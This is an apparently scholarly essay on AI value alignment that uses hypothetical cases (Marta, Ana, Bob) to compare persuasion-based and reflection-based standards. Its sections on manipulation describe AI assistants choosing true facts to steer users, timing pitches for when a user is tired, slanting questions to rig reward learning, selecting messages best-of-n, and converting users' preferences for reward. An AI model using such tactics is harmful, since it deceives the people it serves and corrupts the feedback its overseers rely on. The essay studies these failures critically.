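Marta is thirty-four and has always lived in a religious farming settlement of about three hundred people. The men own the land and speak at meetings. Girls leave school at fourteen, and outside books need an elder's approval. Marta is quick with numbers, has three children, and sincerely believes that she serves God by obeying her husband. She has saved £6,000 from selling quilts. The elders have asked wives to move such savings into their husbands' accounts. Nobody has threatened Marta, and she asks the settlement's AI assistant, which mostly handles orders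 and bookkeeping, to fill in the form.

Marta's one relevant false belief is that the bank would return the money whenever she asked. The assistant corrects it, and she still wants to go ahead. She passes Frankfurt's test because she wants to obey and is glad that she wants to. For Christman's test, the assistant tells her that the elders kept girls' schooling short so that the girls would become obedient wives. Marta says that of course they did, and that she is raising her daughters the same way.

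Signing meets the persuasion standard because Marta already endorses it. Keeping the account may meet it too. If the assistant explained that the bank would freeze her husband's account if he died, she might keep the money so that she could feed the children, which fits her own idea of a good wife. Both the licence reading and the veto reading allow the assistant to help with either choice. The veto reading forbids it to arrange for her to leave the settlement, since nothing it could say would make her agree. Marta has asked for the form, so an assistant that follows her request unless the veto forbids it would fill it in tonight. Neither reading requires it to tell her about the freeze first.

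What the reflective standard recommends depends on the reflection procedure *r*. If *r* gives Marta more facts and a quiet year at home, she probably signs. The philosopher Susan Babbitt argues that Hill's wife would still choose deference even with full information, sound reasoning and a vivid imagination, because she sees being inferior as part of who she is, and that she would need a conversion to choose otherwise. So the designer might add two years in a city, with a job and a flat of her own, after which Marta might well refuse to sign. Different procedures can give different answers in ordinary cases too, but here choosing between them means deciding whether her upbringing was an education or a distortion. The city isn't neutral either, because living there would shape her views about what wages are for. A designer could also delete her deference, and she would then refuse to sign,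 but only because the designer had removed her reason for signing.

Even the Marta who comes back from the city might advise the actual Marta to sign the form, keep a little back, and learn how the bank works, because the actual Marta has to go on living among people who would notice a refusal. Rejecting the role therefore doesn't settle whether she should sign.

Critics of deference would say that an assistant that just fills in the form helps keep Marta subordinate. *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (Lee, 2022) quotes Natalie Stoljar's "feminist intuition" that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity can't be autonomous. Enoch criticises John Stuart Mill for writing as though the consent of women in Mormon polygamous marriages settled whether the state could intervene, without asking what had shaped that consent. Gabriel worries that an AI that responds to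 preferences will act on data reflecting entrenched discrimination. A system that learned from Marta and her neighbours might conclude that women there don't want money, and stop mentioning bank accounts to their daughters.

Marina Oshana thinks the wife in Hill's example lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whatever she may want. If the same is true of Marta, changing her mind wouldn't be enough to make her autonomous, because her husband and the elders would still control her life. Both standards depend only on what some version of Marta would endorse, so they could miss that control entirely.

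Critics of paternalism would reply that Marta is an adult who understands the form. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that seclusion severely limits their education and movement, but they also value the propriety and standing that veiling gives them. Narayan would count a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless she has a serious impairment or someone literally coerces her. Marta's choice meets that standard, and an assistant that overrode it would be one more authority telling her what to do. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that theories that make autonomy depend on decent social conditions lead to perverse conclusions when people use them to limit paternalism. If autonomy protects people from interference and oppression takes it away, the people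 with the least power are the first to lose that protection.

Each side has a point, because Marta's yes can serve as both permission and evidence. Enoch separates two values within autonomy, sovereignty, which is having the last word, and nonalienation, which is having one's own deep commitments settle the matter. He thinks acting on an adaptive preference leaves sovereignty intact, even if the preference isn't fully the person's own. The assistant could therefore accept Marta's yes as permission to fill in the form without counting it as evidence that the arrangement is good for her. A value learner that fits one model to everything people say would treat her yes as both. Separating permission from evidence wouldn't show what is good for Marta, but it would keep the system from giving her daughters less because she had asked for so little.

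The assistant still has to decide what to say before it fills in the form. Andrea Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept subordination, but only one is willing to answer critics. Westlund considers that woman self-governing, even if the critics never convince her. The assistant could ask Marta why she wants to sign and see whether she gives reasons of her own. But her answer would be weak evidence, because people who have fully absorbed an oppressive norm can often defend it confidently.

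Nussbaum thinks politics should aim at what people are able to do and let them decide whether to do it. An assistant that followed her view could explain the frozen account, mention that a joint account exists, and leave the decision to Marta. Even this isn't neutral, since Nussbaum admits that her idea of choice is normative and doesn't match how many people reason. Enoch warns that it is very hard to tell whether a particular preference is adaptive, and that finding out may require morally unacceptable inquiries. To learn whether Marta would want her own money if she lived somewhere fairer, the assistant might have to question her about her marriage on a device the elders can read.

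## Where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins

If the assistant tells Marta that the bank would freeze her husband's account when he dies, she may keep her savings, but if it doesn't mention this, she signs. It needn't lie in either case, and a rule against malice does little to constrain which true things it mentions. The persuasion standard therefore needs a better account of which messages are admissible than "non-malicious", which has only been a placeholder so far.

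### Four tests for one evening

Ana's evening with the photographs is a useful test case because nothing in it is obviously unfair. Every sentence in the pitch was true, though the pitch left out the lease. Suppose also that the assistant chose those sentences from several hundred true ones because it predicted from its record of Ana that they would move her most, and that it waited until ten at night, when she tends to be generous.

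The word "malicious" suggests testing the persuader's intent. If that means ill will, the evening passes the test, because the assistant has none. A designer could widen the test to cover any plan to steer Ana. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) attribute intent to a system when people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which avoids the question of whether it has a mind. In one definition they review, an agent intends an action if it had alternatives and expected this one to serve its goals at least as well as any other. The pitch fits that definition, but so does an honest page of figures about the roof, which the assistant also chose because it expected the page to work. The intent test can also miss manipulation, because a language model may have picked up the guilt trip from novels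 in its training data and use it on Ana without any plan.

Another test is whether the message worked through Ana's reasoning or bypassed it. The classic example of bypassing it is a subliminal message. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, list this among three accounts of manipulation that philosophers have defended. Of the other two, one treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and the other treats it as trickery. The idea of bypassing reasoning still appears in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes manipulation as often covert, and as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid scrutiny.

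But Ana does reason that evening. She asks questions, weighs other people's need against her own comfort, and draws a sensible conclusion from the information she has. The photographs appeal to her feelings, but so do graphic warnings on cigarette packets to smokers' feelings. Carroll and colleagues point out that such warnings aren't clearly manipulative, even though they give smokers no new information. A strict version of the reasoning test would rule out the warnings, and a lenient version would allow the pitch.

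Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, in a way that person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. By this definition, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it influences people openly. A cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level is "plausibly manipulative", since it relies on diners not noticing. They would also object to a psychiatrist's advertisement shown to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst.

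This test handles Ana's case better. She knows the assistant wants her to give, but she doesn't know why it waited until ten o'clock or that it left anything out. It is hard, though, to decide what the assistant must disclose. As Carroll and colleagues note, a person may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Suppose the assistant first tells Ana that it chose the facts most likely to make her generous. Its strategy is no longer hidden, but she still doesn't know about the lease, and at ten at night she may well keep listening. Susser and colleagues accept that a notice alone won't neutralise manipulation, and they think the target would also need to know who is doing it, how, and why.

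They object to hidden influence because it undermines autonomy, which for them includes acting for reasons one recognises as one's own. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to be tested empirically. If Klenk and Hancock are right, a designer can't use Ana's autonomy as a test of whether the assistant manipulated her.

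The last test is whether Ana would accept the method if she knew about it. Carroll and colleagues come close to this when they write that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, as when someone asks a recommender system to get her to study more mathematics. This test works for many cases that the other tests handle poorly. Ana would probably let the assistant skip the dull parts of a survey or show her a photograph to help her understand a figure, but she wouldn't let it choose when to talk to her based on how tired she is.

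A person's approval has to come before the change, because a brainwashed person is glad afterwards that it happened, as Byrnes remarks in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about their meta-preferences, such as how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and perhaps asking again after the change. They add that a platform may have a financial reason to ignore the answer, and that acting on some meta-preferences might be unethical.

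### Explaining and manipulating

Advance approval is also only as reliable as the person's understanding of what she is approving. Armstrong's case of a pleasant ten-minute talk that is also brainwashing shows the problem. Nearly everyone would agree to such a talk with someone they disagree with, but they assume it can't change them much. Yet people have fallen in love in less than ten minutes, and nobody knows how hard it would be for an AI to rewrite someone's goals in that time.

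In the discussion that followed, Armstrong suggested that people judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work. They see nothing wrong with a quiet twenty-minute chat, are wary of someone raving to a mob, and call it brainwashing to keep a person awake for twenty days while repeating the same thing. An AI might get the results of brainwashing with only a quiet chat. One reader asked whether effectiveness is what people object to. Armstrong pointed to conservative parents who dread sending their children to university. He thinks the lectures and teaching methods bother them less than expecting their children to come back with different values.

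He has also argued that there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and explanation. An AI that is on your side and knows more than you do will simplify when it tells you something important. It will leave out details that don't matter and some that arguably do, stress whatever helps you follow, and play down whatever would confuse you. A clever manipulator does the same things. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because someone can mislead you by saying only true things, or even by telling you the whole truth in a well-chosen order. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, I keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes.

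Armstrong concludes that the only difference between honest persuasion and manipulation is whether you understand the situation better at the end. But a designer who rewards an AI for your understanding is rewarding it for putting you in a particular state of mind, which is also what manipulators try to do.

The last step proves less than it seems to. A cook and a poisoner both want you to finish the soup, but that doesn't make cooking a mild form of poisoning. The difference between persuasion and manipulation lies in which state of mind the speaker wants to produce, and people can test for understanding. After the pitch, a friend could ask Ana where she'll be living in May, and her answer would show that she hadn't understood her position. One reader replied to Armstrong that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling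 as indoctrination, so anyone who separates teaching from manipulation relies partly on their own values. That seems right about schooling as a whole, but those values have little bearing on whether Ana knows when her lease ends.

David Krueger, whose question had prompted Armstrong's argument, found a different problem. Someone can end up with a more accurate picture of the world and still choose worse. In his example, adapted here to Ana's savings, she expects a bond fund to return 1% a year and a share fund to return 2%. The true figures are 0.5% and 0.67%, so both guesses are too high, but she ranks the funds correctly and picks the shares. The assistant then shows her a long, accurate record of the share fund. She correctly lowers her estimate for it to 0.67%, still expects 1% from the bonds, and moves her money there, where it earns less. Krueger would call this manipulation if someone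 did it on purpose.

A designer could respond by testing whether the message improved Ana's choices rather than her beliefs. That works for investment funds, where a higher return is better. For the gift, the designer would already have to know how much she ought to give, which is what the persuasion standard was supposed to help determine.

Armstrong does offer one firm test. If an AI that keeps to certain rules can convince anyone of any belief whatever, then the rules don't constrain it, and the conversations probably don't track the truth. Let B be some claim and *b* Ana's believing it after a conversation. If the AI could have talked her into B just as easily had B been false, then:

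Pr(*b* | B) / Pr(*b* | not B) = 1

Ana's conviction then provides no evidence for B. The test works in only one direction, as Armstrong says. A method that can convince people of most falsehoods, but not all, passes the test and could still do plenty of harm.

If the AI argues only for what it believes, Ana's conviction does carry information, because the AI selects what to convince her of. But if the AI is right nine times in ten, she will be too, so listening to its reasons adds nothing she wouldn't have got by just asking for the answer.

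Krueger didn't accept that manipulation is impossible to define. He thought Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions fail, and that it would be very hard to argue that no good one exists. A correct definition might be too complicated for anyone to understand, or the word might cover several ideas that people treat as one. Another reader borrowed a rule from computer security, where allowing a short list of things is usually safer than banning a long one. A designer would then specify what counts as explaining and forbid everything else. Armstrong thought explanation could probably be defined, but he was less sure that explanation without manipulation could be.

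He also didn't think a blurred boundary makes rules useless. Designers can still ban extreme practices, which helps most while the AI's abilities are limited. It also helps if the AI's values are close to ours, since it then has less reason to manipulate anyone. Even without a general theory of manipulation, designers could address most of what went wrong that evening with Ana by forbidding the AI to choose a time when she was tired and requiring it to mention anything that would leave her homeless.

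### Persuaders who mean well

Suppose the assistant follows both rules and sincerely believes that people owe strangers everything they don't need to survive. At eleven in the morning, it tells Ana about the lease and the pension and says that it hopes to change her mind. She raises objections, and it answers each one better than any of her friends could. By lunch she is convinced, and she gives away everything she doesn't need to survive.

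The assistant had no ill will toward her, engaged her reasoning and hid nothing, and she would have agreed in advance to a frank discussion of ethics, so this was honest persuasion on all four tests. But if the assistant is wrong about what people owe to strangers, she has given up a comfortable old age because of a mistake. On the licence reading, the gift was right even if the assistant's moral view was wrong.

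A recent forum post makes a similar argument on a larger scale. Its author worries that a superintelligent AI that is friendly and extremely persuasive but wrong about ethics could permanently set humanity on a bad course. Moral philosophy is a likely place for this to happen because there is no clean way to check its arguments. If developers have philosophers grade an AI's arguments, the AI learns what convinces philosophers. The author suggests penalising the AI whenever it wins approval for something provably wrong, but says this probably wouldn't work.

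Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation does some harm even when it leads people towards goals they chose themselves, because it damages the way they decide. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit disappears one morning. He would be pleased, but also confused and suspicious. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own flat even though a decorator might do it better. They accept that a benefit can outweigh this harm, for example if manipulating someone is the only way to save his life.

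### What the experiments found about truth

How far people can rely on their own judgement against a skilled AI is partly an empirical question. In an encouraging early result, Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the change was still there two months later. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, report that Costello's group partly credited the model's knowledge of obscure versions of each theory and of the arguments against them, which few human partners would have. People apparently gave up a false belief because the model answered the version they held.

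*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites other work which found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy beliefs. Persuasion that works in both directions is only weak evidence that AI persuasion fails Armstrong's test, because it doesn't show that AI can persuade every person of every belief, or that both directions are equally easy.

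*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a position on it before and after. The researchers instructed the models to persuade in different ways, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or providing facts and evidence. They then checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims the models had made.

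Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on information. They moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. So the most effective method looked like honest argument, and a test for emotional tricks or personal targeting would probably not have flagged it.

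But the models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. With the information instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings they could find, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

The evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose with the total number of claims, and the false ones seem to have been a by-product of making so many. Requiring the assistant to tell the truth would therefore prevent false beliefs, but it might not make the assistant much less persuasive.

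The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders who could win cash prizes. The table shows how much each group shifted people's agreement with a policy, relative to a neutral chat, and how much larger the AI's effect was. The AI's lead in the last row comes from a separate experiment with the same debaters.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
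| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the discussion of Armstrong's ten-minute talk, one sceptic said that being a computer doesn't give anyone "charisma powers". The AI in these experiments seems to have won without them. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did as well as the coached debaters. This is some support for banning extreme methods, since a limit on length and speed is easy to specify and removed the AI's entire lead. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached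 champion, which would be more than enough to persuade Ana.

The listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims they heard barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to whether listeners felt they had learned a lot. So Ana can't be relied on to check the facts, at least not during the conversation.

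One experiment resembled her situation. People talked with an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on their decision. The effects on political opinions also mostly faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had disappeared.

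Fading doesn't show that anyone regretted giving, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. But if Ana's conviction fades as the participants' did, she can't reverse the bank transfer, and by the summer she'll have neither the money nor the belief that made her give it away. The participants were strangers who chatted about policy for a quarter of an hour or gave away part of a pound. They weren't grieving and hadn't shared years of messages with the persuader, so these figures shouldn't be used to estimate Ana's odds.

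### Filtering what people hear

If Ana can't tell which claims to trust, a second AI might screen messages for her. Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, questioned this kind of filter in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal. Dai imagined telling his AI assistant to talk to Christiano in his name until Christiano adopted some moral theory and began spreading it. He asked how Christiano's filter could tell this apart from an ordinary conversation about ethics.

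Dai guessed that the filter would model what the real Wei Dai might say and flag anything unusual. He saw a serious drawback in this, because real people change their minds in surprising ways, and the filters might treat someone who did so as compromised. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted. If the filters were bad enough, people might never manage to work together on better ones, since each attempt would look like another attack.

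Christiano would have the filter examine a message's likely effect instead of its author. He thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so an equally capable defender should keep up. Suppose Ana's assistant is estimating X, the amount she would give after ideal deliberation, from X′, the amount she names tonight. A fundraiser's AI sends her photographs. If her assistant knows that such photographs add about £20,000 to whatever she names, it can subtract £20,000. As long as the assistant knows everything the fundraiser's AI knows, the fundraiser can't push its estimate in a direction they could predict. The photographs only make X′ less informative about X.

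A subtler attack is harder to correct for. The fundraiser's AI drafts a dozen messages, each of which an honest person might have written, and sends the one it expects to raise the most money. Ana's assistant sees only that one. Christiano thinks a defender would notice after a few rounds that the errors were consistently in the same direction. But he grants that the defender might not be able to tell a series of selected messages from an honest conversation that leads towards giving because giving is right.

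This attack already exists in a simple form. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, had a chatbot produce at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. With open-source chatbots, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A reader could not have told from a single reply that it had been selected this way.

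Dai worried most about philosophical mistakes that neither the person nor the filter can detect. Nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy, so a filter as clever as the attacker may have the same blind spots. Christiano's main reply was that he hopes people can put off hard moral deliberation until the dangerous period of rapid technological change is over. Ana can't wait as long, because her lease runs out in the spring.

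### The test that leads back to reflection

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, has looked for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into such a system. He starts from ordinary usage. If Bob deceives me about what a button does and I press it, people attribute the event to Bob's will instead of mine. This assumes that the will has no causes, which he thinks is false. The better an AI can predict people, the less use it will have for this assumption, because it will be able to trace all their wants to causes. People also tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. He observes that humans who are good at changing others' wants usually do so and call it inspiration or leadership.

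Byrnes then considers the alternatives. A designer could penalise the AI for any change in what a person wants, but that would penalise telling Ana about the lease, which changes what she wants. The AI could be indifferent to what people end up believing, but then it would teach badly, because explaining something difficult requires noticing where the listener is confused and trying again. He guesses that no precise definition will be useful for building safe AI. One commenter disagrees, arguing that a general intelligence probably breaks a problem into parts and works on them separately, and that it could never finish anything if those parts kept rewriting each other's goals. On this view, there may be a natural form of non-manipulation that every such mind has to discover. Byrnes doubts that minds divide up so neatly, and the commenter admits that the argument doesn't provide the definition.

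Byrnes is most sympathetic to an alternative that compares the person with an imagined copy of herself who has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The AI counsels her if it moves her towards the copy's conclusions and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. This is very nearly the reflective standard. Christiano's filter also depends on that standard, because X is what Ana would conclude after ideal deliberation. So does the account of autonomy that Susser and colleagues use to explain what is wrong with hidden influence. In that account, an autonomous person's motives are ones she could endorse on critical reflection, even if she never reflects on them.

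The acceptance test, which is whether Ana would accept a method if she knew how it worked, also depends on reflection. Tonight's Ana doesn't know how the method works, so somebody would have to tell her, and that explanation is itself a message that could be slanted. If a method is admissible whenever some explanation would get her to accept it, the persuasion standard is circular, and a skilled enough persuader can get any method approved. To prevent this, the Ana who judges the method has to understand it, be free of its influence, and have time to think, which amounts to a reflection procedure. In the earlier notation, a message *m* belongs in M when *r*(*s*) endorses the use of *m* on *s*.

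How much this concedes depends on what Ana has to decide on reflection. In Byrnes's version, the assistant has to know what she would conclude on reflection before it can tell advice from manipulation. But then it already has the reflective standard's answer, and the persuasion standard adds little beyond a requirement to persuade her of it. Byrnes wonders whether this is a definition of manipulation or a different target for AI altogether. He also asks whether the result of reflection is well defined, and whether someone with infinite time to think would go mad.

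Less depends on reflection if it is used to judge only the assistant's methods. The Ana who would give two thirds and the Ana who would give a fifth would probably both be angry to learn that the assistant had waited until she was tired. So reflection might settle how the assistant should talk to her even when it can't settle how much she should give. This definition would help Marta less. After a quiet year at home, she might still think it proper for an elder to decide what she hears about bank accounts, and the definition would then allow the assistant to leave out the freeze because she would approve on reflection.

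## What each standard rewards a learning system for doing

Forbidding the assistant to leave out the lease, or to wait until Ana is tired, limits what it may say. Its choice among the permitted things still depends on the score its designers train it to raise, and the two standards lead to different scores.

### A question with a slant

Suppose Ana is deciding what to do with the savings. Plan A is to put them in a fund that the assistant manages, and plan B is to put them towards a small flat. The assistant is better at running funds than at buying flats, so A is worth 10 points if she wants it and B is worth 4 if she wants it. A plan she doesn't want is worth nothing. Before asking her, the assistant thinks she is equally likely to want either plan.

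The assistant can ask a neutral question, and she will always name the plan she wants. It can instead ask whether she really needs the worry of another property. If it does, she says A whenever she wants A, but also 80% of the time when she wants B. Either way, the assistant carries out the plan she names.

| | Neutral question | Slanted question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana says A | 50% | 90% |
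| Average points, scored by what she says | 7 | 9.4 |
| Average points, scored by what she wants | 7 | 5.4 |

The neutral question gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 on either score. With the slanted question, a score based on what she says gives ½ × 10 + ½ × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) = 9.4, because it counts a mistaken A as a full success. A score based on what she wants gives ½ × 10 + ½ × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4) = 5.4.

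More generally, if the slant has probability *q* of misleading an Ana who wants B, the first score is 7 + 3*q* and the second is 7 − 2*q*. Any extra slant raises the first score and lowers the second. This matters even if the assistant has no wish to deceive her, because training only has to favour whichever wording scored higher.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of the problem. They consider systems that learn a goal and pursue it at the same time. The goal is a reward function, which assigns a score to each complete history of what the system did and observed. Write *h* for a history, π for the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and L(*h*) for the average reward function that the system has learned by the end of *h*. The learning process is **unriggable** when:

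Σₕ P(*h* | π) L(*h*) is the same for every π.

A learning process is **riggable** if the system's actions affect which values it can expect to learn. An assistant that takes Ana's answers at face value has a riggable process, because the neutral question leads it to A half the time and the slanted one does so nine times in ten.

A stronger condition is that the learning process is **uninfluenceable**. This means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system's actions don't affect, and that everything the system observes is evidence about those facts. An assistant that accounts for the slant can learn this way. If Ana says A after the slanted question, its estimate of the chance that she wants A rises to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%. If she says B, the estimate falls to 0. On average the estimate is still 50%, as it was before the question. The slant only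 makes her answer less informative, so this assistant has a reason to ask the neutral question.

Being unriggable isn't enough. Suppose a confusing question makes Ana say A whenever she wants B, and B whenever she wants A. She still says A half the time, so the average lesson is unchanged, and an assistant that trusts her answers still expects 7 points. Scored by what she wants, it gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chess program that will be assigned a side by coin toss and rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of getting either reward stays at one half, but the program can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

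Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, when banking brings in reward more easily. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues simulated this with a robot on a small grid, where money was worth 10 points to a banker and a stethoscope was worth 1 point to a doctor. When both parents would have said doctor, the robot learned not to ask. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it collected the money. It scored 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by the parents' answer. An assistant that expects Ana to say no could likewise learn to stop asking her.

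The reflective standard is uninfluenceable in principle if it refers to *r*(*s*₀), which starts from Ana as she was before the assistant arrived. The persuasion standard is harder to classify. Whether some admissible message would convince today's Ana is also a fact about her that sending a message doesn't change. But the obvious training score for this standard rewards the assistant when Ana says yes at the end of a conversation, and that score is riggable because the assistant chose what she heard.

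One possible fix is to score the assistant by what would have happened without it. Armstrong and colleagues compare three agents whose goal is written in an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote there an hour ago can't change it. An agent told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour can write that goal itself. An agent told to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by writing one. Ana's assistant would similarly aim at what she would have said about the savings if it had never raised the subject.

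That protects Ana from the assistant, but without the conversation she may not have thought about her pension, so her answer isn't the reflective verdict. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid rigging completely, the designers would have to define "what Ana would have said" correctly in advance, and she couldn't fix their mistakes later.

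### Choosing among plans that pass

Even if the assistant can't change the verdict on any single plan, it can choose which plan to propose. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for the inheritance. Ana would endorse 20 of them on reflection, and the assistant could convince her of all 20. It could also convince her of 49 of the other 980 (5%).

This test passes every good plan and fails 95% of the bad ones, but bad plans are so much more common that most of the plans that pass are bad. Of the 69 that pass, 49 are bad, so an assistant that picked one of the 69 at random would be wrong 71% of the time. If the assistant were more persuasive and could convince Ana of a fifth of the bad plans, a random pick from those that pass would be wrong 91% of the time.

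Suppose an opponent can now rebut, as in debate, and talks Ana out of 90% of the 49 bad plans, leaving about 5. If all 20 good plans survive, a random pick from what remains is wrong about 20% of the time. If the opponent also talks her out of half the good plans, a random pick is wrong about a third of the time.

A designer would instead have the assistant rank the surviving plans by estimated quality and choose the top one, which can be much worse than picking at random. Suppose the 20 good plans have estimated scores spread evenly between 0 and 10. The 5 bad plans each have a drawback that nobody has noticed, so their scores are too high and are spread evenly between 0 and 20. A bad plan ranks first whenever at least one of the five scores above 10, which happens 31 times in 32. When none of them does, a bad plan still ranks first one time in five. Overall, the top-ranked plan is bad 97.5%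 of the time, compared with 20% for a plan picked at random.

I chose those ranges to make the point, and other ranges could change the result. Choosing the top-scoring plan would be no worse than choosing at random if good and bad plans had the same spread of scores, and better if bad plans scored lower. The result depends on whether the feature that gets a bad plan past Ana and the opponent also raises its score. It probably will when the score relies on the same kind of judgement. For example, if nobody notices a large fee hidden in an investment's third year, the investment survives the debate and also ranks above an honest one.

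An assistant that predicts what Ana would endorse on reflection also ends up with 69 candidates if it wrongly predicts a yes for 5% of the bad plans. But those 49 plans are errors by the reflective standard, so better predictions would remove them. The licence reading of the persuasion standard doesn't treat them as errors, so a designer who wanted to improve the assistant would have no reason to look for them. The same test is more useful on the veto reading, because it rules out 931 bad plans without implying that the remaining 69 are right.

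### When the person changes too

In both examples, what Ana wants stays the same while the assistant learns about it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They begin with a Markov decision process, the usual model of a system that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probabilities for what each action leads to, and a reward for each step. They then add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

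The same event can then get different scores, depending on which version of the person scores it. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now never wants to see them, but he would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

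Suppose the system adds up the satisfaction Bob feels at each moment. The first conspiracy video subtracts 100 points from the total, but each later one adds 100, so converting him raises the total over any period longer than two steps. That seems plainly wrong, but not because of the numbers, since the same model could describe a good teacher giving violin lessons that a child hates for a month and then loves for life. Carroll and colleagues say that a case's formal structure may not be enough to identify the right objective.

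They compare eight objectives. The table applies each one to Ana.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, Ana as she is then | Changing her against her present wishes, if later Anas enjoy the result enough |
| Final reward | For every moment, Ana as she is at the end | Any change that leaves her approving |
| Initial reward | For every moment, Ana as she is at the start | Keeping her to her present views, or serving them in a way that later makes her miserable |
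| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have become without the AI | Influence that those Anas would approve of, but with no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana at each moment, but her views must develop as they would have without the AI | Very little that might change her mind |
| Myopic reward | Ana as she is now, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
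| Privileged reward | One version of Ana that the designer picks | Whatever that version wants, even if it moves the actual Ana away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every Ana she could become | Only what none of them thinks is worse than having no AI |

Final reward most closely matches a score based on Ana's yes after a conversation. Carroll and colleagues put standard chatbot training on human ratings in roughly this group, because raters judge a reply after reading it. If the reply flattered the rater or hid something from her, that has already affected her judgement.

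They class Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as privileged reward, and the reflective standard belongs in that category too. Choosing the right version of a person doesn't rule out bad influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will hate the life if he gets it. An AI that serves his original wish will push him into that life and keep him there even after he comes to hate it. Railton's extra step, asking what the adviser would want for the actual Derek, gives some protection against this.

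Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't mount a slow campaign to change someone's mind, but it also ignores the trust it will lose by serving clickbait. Planning years ahead takes the lost trust into account, but it also gives the system time to make up the reward it loses while converting Bob. For a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that scores real-time reward over a long enough period will always make the change if the person's average satisfaction is higher afterward. An assistant with a ten-year horizon might therefore score higher by teaching Ana to want less.

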